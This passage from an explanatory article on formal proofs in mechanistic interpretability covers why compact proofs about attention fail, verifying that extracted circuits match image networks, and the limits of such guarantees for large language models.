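The shortest proofs fail because of small parts of the weights that nobody can explain. In these models, attention multiplies several matrices together, and the dominant pattern in the product ("larger numbers get more attention") is about 620 times as strong as the next. The rest looks like noise and hardly affects the answers.

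To save computation, Gross and colleagues tried approximating each matrix by its main pattern before multiplying. The parts left out were small, but the proof had to allow for them combining in the worst possible way. The resulting error estimate was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the accuracy bound useless. Multiplying the full matrices would fix this, but it would require the computation they were trying to avoid.

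They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why errors don't build up in a network. If so, the problem will be worse in a model with a hundred layers than in one with a single layer. They suggest settling for arguments about what typically happens, which would be shorter but would give up the formal guarantee.

The task was also unusually simple to specify, because "return the largest number" defines the right answer for every input. Nobody can write such a definition for predicting the next word in a sentence.

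### Circuits that provably match the network

A proof can compare the substitute with the original network, which avoids having to specify the right answers. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) do this for circuits in small image networks in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*. They join the network and a candidate circuit into one larger network that sends the same input to both. They then use the verifier α,β-CROWN to try to prove that the two outputs differ by at most a chosen amount δ for every image in a region. Like translation validation for compilers, this checks a particular replacement and doesn't require trust in the method that found it.

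The search starts with the whole network and removes one part at a time, leaving a part out only if the proof still succeeds. Hadad and colleagues compared this with the usual method, which checks agreement only on sampled images.

| Images | Circuits from sampling that match throughout the region | Circuits from proofs that match | Average size (sampling, proofs) | Average time with proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
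| CIFAR-10 photographs | 46.5% | 100% | 16.5, 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits | 19.2% | 100% | 12.6, 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 27.6% | 100% | 28.9, 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Aircraft taxiing | 9.5% | 100% | 5.8, 6.8 | 3 minutes |

Circuit size is the number of neurons for the digits and the number of filters, which are larger groups of units, for the rest. The usual sampling method takes less than a second, but most of its circuits fail to match the network on some inputs close to the images used to find them. The proved circuits are only slightly larger, so the sampling method seems to leave out a few parts that matter.

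A circuit can also contain parts that only seem essential. Suppose a network adds x, y and −y. Removing only y or only −y changes the answer, but removing both leaves x, the original answer. A search that removes one part at a time would keep all three. Hadad and colleagues prove that their search avoids this problem under certain conditions. Cancelling parts may be common in large models, because neighbouring layers often cancel each other's effects.

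*Certified Circuits* (2026) instead guarantees that the search will return the same circuit after a limited number of changes to the example data. This makes an explanation more reliable, but it doesn't prove that the circuit matches the network.

### Running the substitute

Hadad and colleagues' proofs come closest to what an engineer would need to replace part of a network. If no class's score can differ by more than δ between the circuit and the original network, and the circuit's highest score leads the next by more than 2δ, the original must choose the same class. Suppose δ is 0.5 and the circuit scores "stop sign" at 7 and "speed limit" at 5. In the worst case, the original's scores are 6.5 and 5.5, so it still chooses "stop sign". An engineer could use the circuit whenever the lead is large enough and run the full network otherwise.

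The engineer would also need to check that each new image lies inside a region the proof covers. Most new images would lie outside these regions, which, like those for local robustness, are small neighbourhoods of particular images.

Large language models are further from this. Ladner and Althoff's rigorous bounds on single layers of GPT-2 are the kind of εᵢ the error formula requires, but the total error bound is useful only if the amplification factors for all the later layers are also small. Transcoders don't remove this difficulty. Their features are easier for a person to read than neurons, but the replacement model keeps the original attention layers and adds millions of features, so a verifier has a larger network to analyse.
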